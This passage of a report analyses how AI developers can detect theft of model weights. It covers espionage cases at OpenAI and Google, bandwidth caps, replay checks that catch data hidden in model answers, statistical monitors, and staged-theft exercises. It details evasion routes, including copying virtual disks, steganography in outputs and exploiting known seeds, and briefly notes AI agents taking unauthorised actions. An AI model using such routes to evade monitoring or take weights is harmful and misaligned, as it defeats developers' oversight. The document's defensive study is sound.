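The known cases at AI developers involve information about models and hardware, not weights. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star that relies on two unnamed people, reports that executives told staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The executives reasoned that the hacker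 had taken no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

The story appeared in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting. During that time, a count of publicly known breaches at AI companies would have missed one that OpenAI's whole staff had heard about. Because OpenAI decided not to involve law enforcement, the FBI also could not check the company's view of who the hacker was. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputes many of his claims about its work.

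Much more is known about Linwei Ding, because his case went to trial. Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this period he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another.

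He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them, according to The Wire China, which drew on the trial testimony. Pasting removed the authors' identifiers and folder names that Google's leak-detection software relied on. The uploads were also hard to spot because Google recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices.

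Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China looking for investors, while an intern swiped his badge to make it seem that he was in the office. He denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case, although Ding had by then uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

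Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up at an investor event in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, according to DIGITIMES's *Chinese ex-Google employee stole company's AI secrets*. More than 19 months had passed since the first upload. Unlike many victims of espionage, Google had kept the records it needed, but no rule flagged the uploads, and an investigator later accepted an innocent explanation for a small part of them. FireEye's staff kept investigating an alert that looked just as ordinary.

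In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

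Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." This is the most worrying part of the case for estimating detection probability, because Ding used his own work laptop and his own name, advertised his link to Google on a stage, and still went unnoticed until a tip arrived. A professional would presumably have avoided such publicity. Developers' monitoring can also be slow with software, as in 2026, when they were late to notice some unauthorised actions by their own AI agents.

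### Whether weights are easier to watch

A developer could reply that these cases are weak evidence about the theft of weights. The weights file is very large, so copying it should be easier to notice than copying a few thousand pages. Few people need direct access to the file, and the developer can guard it far more closely than email or engineering notes. A median of 122 days for whole company networks would then be much too pessimistic for the few systems that hold the weights.

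This argument is a good one when the thief is someone like Ding. His job gave him access to the documents he took, and his uploads were a tiny fraction of the daily traffic. If only a few accounts can read the weights, security staff can investigate every unusual access. Weights that take up terabytes are also too large to paste into a notes app.

Close guarding is less reassuring against a state. The Cyber Safety Review Board described signing keys as the crown jewels of a cloud company, and Microsoft still lost one without noticing. Security researchers also link Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a company whose login devices tens of millions of people used. Microsoft's loss was partly due to poor practice. It had stopped replacing old keys in 2021 and lacked controls that other cloud companies had, so a more careful company might have kept the key safe. But a developer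 that cites close guarding as evidence has to show that its practice is better than Microsoft's was.

A developer also has more copies of the weights to monitor than you might expect. A model that serves millions of customers has to be loaded onto many servers, and researchers need copies for testing. RAND's list of attack routes includes copies on forgotten machines.

An intruder may also be able to avoid the monitored server. Companies often run several virtual machines on one physical computer, managed by a program called a hypervisor. Standard security tools work inside the virtual machines but often can't run on the hypervisor. Mandiant describes intruders who copied entire virtual disks from the underlying storage without logging in to the machines whose data they took. A developer that kept weights on such a disk and monitored only logins and file access inside the virtual machine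 would record nothing unusual.

Even if no weights are stored in the ordinary office network, an intruder who spends months there can learn which employees have access to them, how the developer moves its models between servers and what sets off an alarm. The signing key was scarce and supposedly well protected, but it was small enough to leave the network in any message. Model weights are much larger, and their size is the defender's most dependable advantage against a patient state intruder, but it helps only if the developer measures what leaves its servers.

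## Monitoring data that leaves the servers

To take model weights over a network, a thief has to send a very large file through connections that the developer can measure. The time this takes is

T = M / u

where M is the size of the file and u is the amount of stolen data that leaves each day without anyone stopping it. A 1 TB model takes one day at 1 TB a day and 100 days at 10 GB a day. A developer has little control over M, so it has to lower u. It can cap the total amount of data that leaves, and it can check that the traffic it still allows consists of genuine answers to customers.

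### Limits on outbound bandwidth

In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued for a cap on outgoing data in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A cap low enough to stop the theft of emails or source code would also block traffic the business needs. Weights are so large that a cap might let ordinary traffic through and still prevent a thief who controls every server in the data centre from sending the whole file out over the network.

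The cap has to be high enough to let customers' answers through, so the proposal depends on how M compares with all the text the model will ever produce. Greenblatt expected the two to be fairly close for a developer's best model. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens (word fragments) of training data, and a company that expected to generate vastly more text than the model was trained on would do better to spend the money on training a better model. His example is a hypothetical 100 TB model that writes a short book for everyone on Earth, about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. The books take up 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights, and 100 TB at 1 bit per token, the same size as the weights.

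Reaching such figures takes heavy compression. The developer puts a weaker model, one whose theft it could accept, on both sides of the boundary. This model predicts each next token, and the protected server sends only the bits needed to correct the predictions, so predictable text requires very few bits. In a small experiment with weak models, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. A developer can also keep prompts, discarded drafts and most of the model's reasoning inside the data centre.

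Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the plan about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past physical security. He gave caps and compression about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. He was most unsure about how much text a model produces relative to its size, which developers know much better than outsiders.

Later estimates are less favourable. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up roughly 1 TB, which makes T one day in the worst case. At that rate, a model that produced most of this text for a year would send out hundreds of times its own size, so a cap could slow a theft but not prevent it. In the paper's tests, lossless compression reduced chat text to about 9% of its size, which would extend T from one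 day to about ten. A more drastic method, in which a small public model sends yes-or-no questions to the large one, would extend it to about 250 days, but it works on only some questions. One reader of the post estimated that a data centre sends 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that frontier weights take up 1 to 10 TB, which would put T without compression between 2.4 hours and ten days.

These are worst cases because they assume the thief gets the whole allowance. Sending nothing but weights for a day would leave every customer without an answer, which people would notice. A thief who wanted to keep the service running, and who sent the file separately from the answers, could use only the headroom that the cap leaves for busy periods. If the cap is 20% above normal traffic of 1 TB a day, a 1 TB file takes five days. Thieves can also compress the weights, though, so the file may be smaller. *Aggressive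 Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this considerably reduces the protection that a cap gives.

Unlike most alarms, a count of outgoing bytes doesn't depend on anyone recognising the thief. If the total sent since training began were smaller than any usable version of the weights, no complete copy could have left over that connection. Real traffic is much larger, so the developer would have to show that the model's genuine answers account for nearly all of it. The count must also be accurate even if an intruder controls the servers. Greenblatt suggested splitting the optical fibre so that several independent meters measure the same traffic, building some of the meters from different hardware, and using a cable that physically can't exceed a low upload rate.

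A longer T also gives other alarms more time to go off. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median time to discover espionage was 122 days. Suppose that discovery is equally likely every day and, generously, that every operation is eventually discovered. The chance of catching the thief is then 0.6% within one day, 5.5% within ten days and 68% within 200. Stretching a theft to ten days therefore helps little unless the developer has something faster than ordinary intrusion detection, such as an alarm on outgoing traffic.

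In May 2025, Anthropic announced a control that limits the rate at which data leaves the systems holding its model weights. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company called the control preliminary. It expected to reach limits "over time" that would make it very difficult to remove the weights before detection, which implies that the limits were not yet that low.

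Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the control as more experimental than the company's other main measures. Setting limits had already helped in another way, by forcing staff to learn how data flows out of the company's systems. The report doesn't give the limit, the size of the model or the time a theft would take, so an outsider can't calculate T. Anthropic didn't design these protections to stop employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

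### Rerunning answers on a trusted server

No cap on outgoing data can close the channel that carries answers to customers. An intruder who controls the server that generates those answers could hide data in their wording, and an accomplice posing as a customer could recover it. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography. Filters for gibberish or unlikely phrasing don't stop it if the altered text still reads naturally.

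Replay checking works because a model's answers are almost reproducible. At each step the model gives every possible token a score. In one common method, the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

Y* = the token i with the largest value of s_i / c + g_i

Here s_i is the model's score for token i, c is a setting called temperature, which controls how varied the text is, and g_i is the random number. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the developer can record. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should generate the same token Y* at every position. If the customer received a different token, either a harmless error occurred or someone changed the token.

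Harmless mismatches happen because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many requests the server is handling. The difference rarely matters, but it can change which token the model outputs when two are almost tied. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times. When they merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever the texts diverge, about 95% of the points had only one continuation. With a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

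The check is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer. A model normally has to produce each token before it can start on the next, but the trusted server already has the finished text and can process all positions at once.

The developer can also check a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes barely depend on the total traffic, so checking a busy service need not take much more work than checking a quiet one. If the intruder can predict which answers will be checked, they will hide the data in the others.

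### How much a hidden leak can carry

Rinberg and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold for any thief, even one with a better method than they could think of. They modeled the theft as a game in which the attacker controls the server and receives the seed and a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights. The attacker hides the string in an answer, and a checking rule called the warden either flags the answer or lets it pass. If it passes, an accomplice tries to reconstruct the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is right.

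A warden is "(α, ε)-exfiltration secure" if it flags at most a fraction α of honest answers and no attacker's chance of winning exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that a blind guess wins, by more than ε.

If the warden would let only N different answers pass, the attacker can convey at most log₂ N bits by choosing among them, whatever code the attacker and the accomplice have agreed on. The same limit applies to single tokens. If the warden would accept only one choice at 98 positions in a 100-token stretch and either of two at the other 2, the whole stretch can carry at most 2 bits. Without a check, each token could be any of roughly 65,000 and carry 16 bits, so the stretch could carry 1,600 bits.

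Rinberg and colleagues tested how many choices a real warden would leave by running two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their warden first estimated how plausible each token was, given the seed and the usual numerical noise. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, this estimate alone wrongly gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. They therefore added a second test, which checked whether the token was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were applied. They called a token "suspicious" if it failed only the first test and "dangerous" if it failed both.

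For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the warden limited a thief to sending less than 0.5% of the maximum amount of information, which makes a theft more than 200 times slower.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate for this result of below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The second is more likely, since the graphs show the rate in per cent. The difference matters because the rate is per token. If the errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one token wrongly classed as dangerous at a rate of 0.01%, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

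The traffic figure contains a similar slip. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the check would increase the time needed to send out a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200. Gb normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so sending the model would take eight days even without the check. The calculation works if they meant gigabytes, because the check would then limit the thief to 0.5% of 1 TB, or 5 GB, a day.

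The removal times below, for different sizes and traffic volumes in gigabytes, assume that the thief uses everything the control allows.

| Size of the weights | Text sent per day | Cap at the level of traffic | Answers compressed to a tenth, cap lowered to match | Replay checks that allow 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 200 days |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 20 days |
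| 10 TB | 1 TB | 10 days | 100 days | 5.5 years |

The factor of 200 is large partly because the comparison is with a thief who uses the full capacity of every token, which would turn every answer into nonsense. A thief who kept the text readable would leak data more slowly even without replay checks, so the checks would slow that thief by a smaller factor. The ceiling of 5 GB a day is more useful to a developer, and the true leak would probably be lower, because the calculation assumes the accomplice has an exact copy of the model's probabilities. However, the 0.5% comes from ordinary prompts. According to *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), an attacker who also chooses the prompts can double the leak, which cuts the slowdown to about 100 times.

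Rinberg and colleagues argue that a leak lasting months or years may not matter, because the model could be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. This is a fair point about commercial value, but a misuse safety case can't rely on it so easily. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen can still do so months later. Its theft matters less only if, by then, equally capable models without safeguards are freely available or other defences have improved.

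### Adding up weak evidence

A developer that checks answers this way still has to decide how anomalous they must be to trigger an alarm, a choice Rinberg and colleagues left to each company. If a single dangerous token is enough, honest traffic will eventually cause false alarms, but if the developer ignores occasional anomalies, a patient thief can hide stolen data among them.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposed a way to add up the evidence over many answers while limiting false alarms. In tests on four open models with up to 32 billion parameters, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens in honest traffic failed to match, depending on the model, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. Counting the answers with a mismatch would therefore reveal very little.

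The size of the mismatch is more informative. When the two leading tokens were almost tied, they swapped places in roughly 10% to 40% of cases, but when one was far ahead this happened less than 0.1% of the time. Rounding is therefore an unlikely explanation for a mismatch where the expected token had a clear lead. The method sets seven thresholds for this lead, starting at zero, and checks whether each answer contains a mismatch with a lead at or above each threshold. Each answer gives seven yes-or-no results, regardless of its length.

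The developer first has to learn how often honest answers give a yes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 honest answers to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure the rates. With so few answers, a measured rate could be too low by chance, so they replaced each rate with a cautious upper limit, q. All seven limits hold at once with 99.5% probability. If none of the 125 answers gives a yes at some threshold, q is still about 5.6%. With no yes in 10,000 answers, q would be about 0.07%.

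Monitoring then works like a series of bets that the server is cheating. Each threshold starts with a stake of 1, and after every answer the monitor multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier answers. It is zero unless those answers suggest a rate above q, and it can't exceed 0.5/q. With q at 5.6% and the largest allowed bet, a yes multiplies the stake by about 9.4 and a no halves it. The monitor averages the seven stakes and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200.

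If the server is honest and the limits are right, no bet makes money on average. A theorem by Jean Ville then implies that the chance of the average stake ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. Adding the 0.5% chance that one of the limits is wrong means the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Most alarm systems can only limit false alarms per day or per thousand events, and over a year of traffic these can overwhelm the security team. Staff have much less reason to dismiss an alarm from a monitor that will probably never raise a false one.

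Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it against two kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know the seed, so can't tell which token the trusted server expects. The second knows the seed and can confine changes to places where harmless mismatches are common. They built 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and attack.

The monitor caught the attacker without the seed in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no alarm on any honest stream. At the leak rates in the test, the attacker would have got out roughly 100 bytes by then. Even if the developer checked only one answer in 10,000, the loss would be around a megabyte, a millionth of a 1 TB file. A version of the earlier warden that raised the alarm at the first dangerous token, run for comparison, missed this attacker in every stream and raised a false alarm on every honest stream.

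The attacker with the seed was much harder to catch. The table shows the leak rate in bits per token and the share of streams in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
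| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference might send a token to a different sub-network and cause a larger error, which would explain why these models have more harmless mismatches that could conceal a theft. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from the effects of other differences.

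These misses are less alarming when the target is a whole model. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest leak would have carried less than 300 bytes in 250 answers. At that rate, moving 1 TB through a service that sends 1 TB of text a day would take about a year and a half, even if the thief altered every answer. The monitor would see far more than 250 answers in that time. If the leak produces a yes more often than q allows, the stakes will grow and the alarm should eventually go off. If it doesn't, more answers won't help, because the guarantee that limits false alarms on honest traffic also applies to a thief who stays within the same limits. Measuring the honest rates on many more answers would tighten those limits, but the study didn't test how much this would help.

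A 256-bit encryption key, however, is small enough to fit into about 30 answers at the same rate. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights would need to extract only the key.

The perfect score against the attacker without the seed also calls for some caution. All 1,000 streams for a model reshuffle the same 250 answers, so they are not independent attacks. Every answer was altered, whereas a real thief could alter only a small share and accept a slower leak. The servers handled one request at a time, while a commercial service handles many at once, which is a common source of numerical noise. The 1% bound also holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were when the developer measured the honest rates. The developer may have to measure those rates again after a software update, and if the intruder is already there, the new baseline will include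 the leak.

Keeping the seed from the intruder is therefore worth some effort. A developer could generate the random numbers on a separate, protected machine and release them only as the server needs them. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat the case where the attacker has the seed as a stress test, since they don't assume the seed would stay secret if the whole server were compromised.

### What traffic monitoring misses

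Bandwidth limits and replay checks apply only to the connections where a developer installs them, so they don't cover someone who carries a storage device out of the building. Greenblatt proposed a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance crews who watch one another, but still listed smuggling by staff among the remaining risks.

Copies of the weights outside the servers that answer customers need their own protection. Backups are often stored on other systems. Training clusters hold the weights before any customer uses the model, so they have no customer answers to rerun. Their cap on outgoing data could be much stricter because they don't serve the public, but engineers still move large files in and out of them for legitimate reasons. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a developer with valid credentials who copies a complete model to outside storage.

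Partners' data centres are another gap. Cloud companies run some developers' models on their own hardware, where the developer may not control the network. Anthropic requires such partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. It gives nine examples, including audit logging, penetration testing and protection against insiders. Bandwidth limits are not among them, though the list may not be complete.

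Replay checking also depends on the trusted server, which holds another copy of the model that thieves could target. An intruder who controls this server can approve altered answers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a separate team run it, with simple code and almost no outbound connection, since it has to report little more than whether an answer passed. The logs also need protection. If an intruder can send an answer without logging it, or log a different answer, the trusted server won't check the text that was actually sent. The checks also don't cover data hidden in something other than words, such as the timing of messages.

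Some misuse leaves the model's normal output unchanged. In distillation, the customer receives genuine answers, so a replay reproduces every token. An intruder might also leave the weights where they are and run the model on the developer's own servers without its classifiers. Greenblatt considered this probably much less bad than losing the weights, but it would undermine a misuse safety case even though the premise that the weights had not been stolen would still be true.

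The routes that monitoring misses can affect d, the chance of detecting a theft, more than the quality of the monitoring does. Suppose 60% of thieves of a certain kind would use a monitored connection, where the developer would notice 95% of them, and 40% would use another route, where it would notice 20%. Then d is 0.65. Raising the 95% to 99% adds only about 0.02, but if half of the first group learn about the monitoring and choose another route, d falls to about 0.43. The monitoring may still have helped, because the other routes could be harder and some thieves might give up. That benefit belongs in p, the chance of theft, and the developer would need separate evidence for it.

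No frontier developer is publicly known to run replay checks on its production traffic. Anthropic's May 2025 report, which predates both replay papers, describes no such check. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so the company at least knows the method well. Rinberg and colleagues also thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but they don't name a company. Developers have a reason to run replay checks even if they think this kind of theft is unlikely, because the checks also reveal software bugs and wrongly configured servers.

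## Penetration tests and detection exercises

In a penetration test, an authorised team tries to break into a developer's network using the methods of real intruders, then reports how far it got. The result is mainly evidence about p, the chance that a thief would succeed. If the developer also counts how many of the attacks its staff noticed, it can measure d, the chance of detecting a theft, on its own systems.

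### How a penetration test runs

The client and the testers first agree on a scope, which lists the systems the testers may attack and their goal, such as reading a particular file. Testers who exceed the owner's permission may be committing a crime, for example under Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Rules of engagement set out which methods the team may use and whom to call if something breaks. The team then has a fixed period, often a few weeks, to look for exposed machines, trick staff into giving up passwords, exploit unpatched software and use each foothold to reach the next system. Its report describes the weaknesses it found, the route it took and how to close that route.

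An ordinary penetration test may cover only one application, and the security staff often know it is happening. Such a test is fine for finding flaws to fix, but it reveals little about weight theft if it leaves out the research cluster or a cloud partner's data centre. If staff expect the attack, the test also can't show how often they would notice an unexpected one.

### Threat-led exercises in finance

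A threat-led exercise imitates a particular adversary's attack on live systems, without warning the defenders. The practice is well developed in banking, where British regulators have run a programme called CBEST since 2014 and the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU. EU law makes such tests mandatory for significant banks that the ECB identifies, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow.

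The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, describes a project that takes nine to twelve months. The regulator chooses the services to test, the bank proposes the systems behind them, and the two agree on what the testers should try to do. An intelligence company then spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank and how, and writes scenarios based on real groups' methods. A separate testing company turns the scenarios into an attack plan. During a testing phase of about 14 weeks, it tries to reach "flags", agreed targets that represent what the real group would want.

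Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, and the group must tell the regulator if anyone else finds out. Testers must also report a bank that tries to improve its result, for instance by tipping off its security staff or leaving a weak system out of scope. After the test, the testers interview the security staff and assess the bank's detection and response.

Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a working account inside the network, so that they can still test what lies behind a strong outer defence. A test of weight security could start from the laptop of an engineer who already has some access. The Bank of England values simulations of privileged insiders because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), testers should log every leg-up, and a leg-up should never disable a security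 control or give them the flag itself.

The framework requires at least three scenarios, which together must cover disrupted services, corrupted data and leaked information. It would need some adjustment for model weights, because a developer seeking evidence about theft would want every scenario to involve leaked information.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) found weaknesses at banks across 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks dealt with callers without properly checking who they were. Some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their networks. Testers could disguise their traffic as legitimate or open outbound connections from unmonitored devices, and someone stealing model weights would want to do the same.

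Some of the 469 successes may be very minor, since the regulators' list of tactics begins with gathering employees' names and email addresses. The publication also doesn't give the number of tactics that failed or that defenders noticed, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from it, even for banks.

### What success and failure show

If testers reach the weights even once, anyone with their skills and starting position could have stolen them. The test gives the developer a specific route to look for in its old logs, though it doesn't show that a theft took place. Hacktron AI's break-in at OpenAI showed that an outsider could reach private code, but not whether anyone could have gone on to reach the weights.

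A failed attempt shows only that this team, within these limits, didn't find a way in. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its network has a weakness through which a crime syndicate could reach the weights, and that the testers would find such a weakness 60% of the time. If they fail, the chance falls to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

This is a useful reduction. But the testers might have a 5% chance of finding a weakness that only a leading intelligence service could exploit, and finding nothing would then lower the probability that one exists from 50% to only 49%.

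The Bank of England and the ECB both stress that their tests are not pass or fail. At the end of a CBEST test, the testers give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. A safety case that cites testers' failure to break in should include that opinion.

The gap between testers and a state is partly a matter of law and ethics, and partly of money and time.

| What a state can do | Limit on testers | Partial substitute |
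|---|---|---|
| Bribe or threaten staff | The ECB tells banks to forbid it in testers' contracts | Borrow an employee's account |
| Get an agent hired | A test is too short for an agent to earn trust | Simulate an insider with a real user profile and laptop |
| Tamper with hardware | Suppliers' factories are normally out of scope | Start from a machine assumed to be compromised |
| Spend years | About 14 weeks for CBEST testing, at least 12 for TIBER-EU | Leg-ups and inside information |
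| Use a stockpile of unknown software flaws | Few testers have one to spend on a client | Assume that the first break-in has succeeded |

The ECB's sample method includes planting hardware Trojans, devices that keep a connection into the network open, so a testing team may be able to leave one in the client's office. But the team would need the supplier's consent to alter a chip before the client buys it.

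The substitutes test what happens after an intruder gets in, not how hard it is to get in, and they can miss attacks that combine several compromises. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve access to model weights. A team with one borrowed account can test whether that rule works, but not whether a foreign government could recruit both employees. Leg-ups that disable security controls are banned, so an unknown flaw in a control, such as the device that caps outgoing data, may also go untested.

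Real attackers can also make more attempts than a test does. RAND estimated that the attackers SL4 should stop can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, while a TIBER-EU test may try three scenarios. Test results also go out of date, because a test done before a new data centre opened is no evidence about that data centre. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists new computing capacity, spread over providers with uneven security, as one reason that protecting weights gets harder, according to a post of the same name on the blog ai.rud.is (2026).

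### Staging a theft and counting the alarms

A developer can measure d by staging only the theft, without the break-in. It creates a file of random data with the size and format of real weights and stores it under the same protections. A small team then tries several ways of moving the file to an outside server that the developer controls. These might include a single fast transfer, a slow transfer spread over weeks, hiding pieces in backup traffic, and copying a whole virtual disk from the underlying storage. The security staff don't know about the exercise, and the developer counts how many attempts the staff notice before a deadline set in advance.

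The nearest established practice is probably purple teaming, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) defines as collaborative work between the attacking and defending teams. It is a good way to tune alarms, but a count of detected attacks is unbiased only if the defenders don't know about the exercise.

If they catch all n staged thefts, the reasoning that limited the theft rate after a run of clean years also gives a 95% lower bound on d:

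d = 0.05^(1/n)

The table also includes results with misses, which need a slightly longer calculation.

| Thefts staged | Noticed | 95% lower bound on d |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 15 | 54% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 93 | 92 | 95% |

Catching 20 out of 20 staged thefts would be valuable evidence that criminals had not stolen the weights. If the prior chance of theft by a crime syndicate is 5%, as assumed earlier, a d of 86% and no detected theft reduce it to about 0.7%. To support the d of about 96% needed for the state service, the developer would have to stage 74 thefts, each as hard to notice as a real one, and catch them all.

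That last condition is the hardest to meet. The formula treats the staged thefts as a random sample of the thefts it is supposed to describe, but nobody can sample an intelligence service's future operations. The developer stages the tactics it has thought of, which are likely to be the ones it has built alarms for. Suppose only half of the thieves in some class would use one of these tactics, and the developer knows nothing about its chances of catching the rest. Catching 20 out of 20 staged thefts then supports an overall d of only 43%, and no number of further repeats could raise that figure above 50%.

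Repeating a tactic can also add less evidence than it seems to. A rule that flags every transfer above 100 GB will catch 20 large transfers out of 20, but the developer has learned only that this one rule works. If the 20 attempts consist of four tactics tried five times each, and each tactic either always or never sets off an alarm, the effective sample size is 4 and the bound drops to 47%. A developer that can make 20 attempts would learn more by trying 20 different tactics, even though the result is more likely to include an embarrassing miss.

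The developer also has to decide what counts as detecting a theft. An alert shouldn't count if nobody reads it or an analyst closes it as harmless. By this standard, Google at first missed Linwei Ding's theft, because an investigator closed the case. A realistic exercise would therefore let the investigation continue and have a cooperating employee ready with a plausible excuse. It should also record whether each missed theft left no trace, triggered no detection rule or fooled the analyst, because each failure needs a different fix.

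Frequent exercises can change how staff respond. Staff who have seen three staged thefts in a month may be unusually alert, which inflates the number of staged thefts they detect, or they may assume that the next alarm is another drill.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing with expert red-teamers" as part of its security standard for more dangerous models. In the report accompanying its new protections that month, Anthropic wrote that outside experts simulate attacks on the company and probe for weaknesses that could expose the weights. It didn't say how many tests the experts had run, how far they had got or how often its staff had noticed them.

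Later documents add little about testing. The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls but gives no test results. The same report calls earlier policies' lists of required controls "overly rigid", so the 2025 wording on testing may no longer bind the company. The August 2026 report also lists ten controls, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which.

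Anthropic has been more open about other kinds of test. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, according to ai.rud.is. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, gives full counts for a test of the company's misuse classifiers. Anthropic has published nothing comparable about tests of its weight security.

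The same update describes a prototype that runs on production traffic and checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. This resembles the replay checks that could expose data hidden in answers, though the update doesn't specify whether the prototype reruns the outputs. Anthropic has also begun signing its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless glitch. Staged leaks could show what these checks miss, but the update doesn't mention any.

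Some secrecy is justified, because a list of the tactics that worked would help the next thief. The Bank of England avoids this problem by pooling anonymous findings from many firms, which would be harder with only a handful of frontier developers. But a developer could publish the number of staged thefts, the number its staff noticed, the deadline and the testers' starting access without naming any tactics. Readers can't estimate d from a statement like "We test our defences". If the developer reported that its staff noticed 17 of 20 staged thefts within a day, readers would have a starting point, even if the true figure for theft by a state were much lower.

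### Tests run by AI

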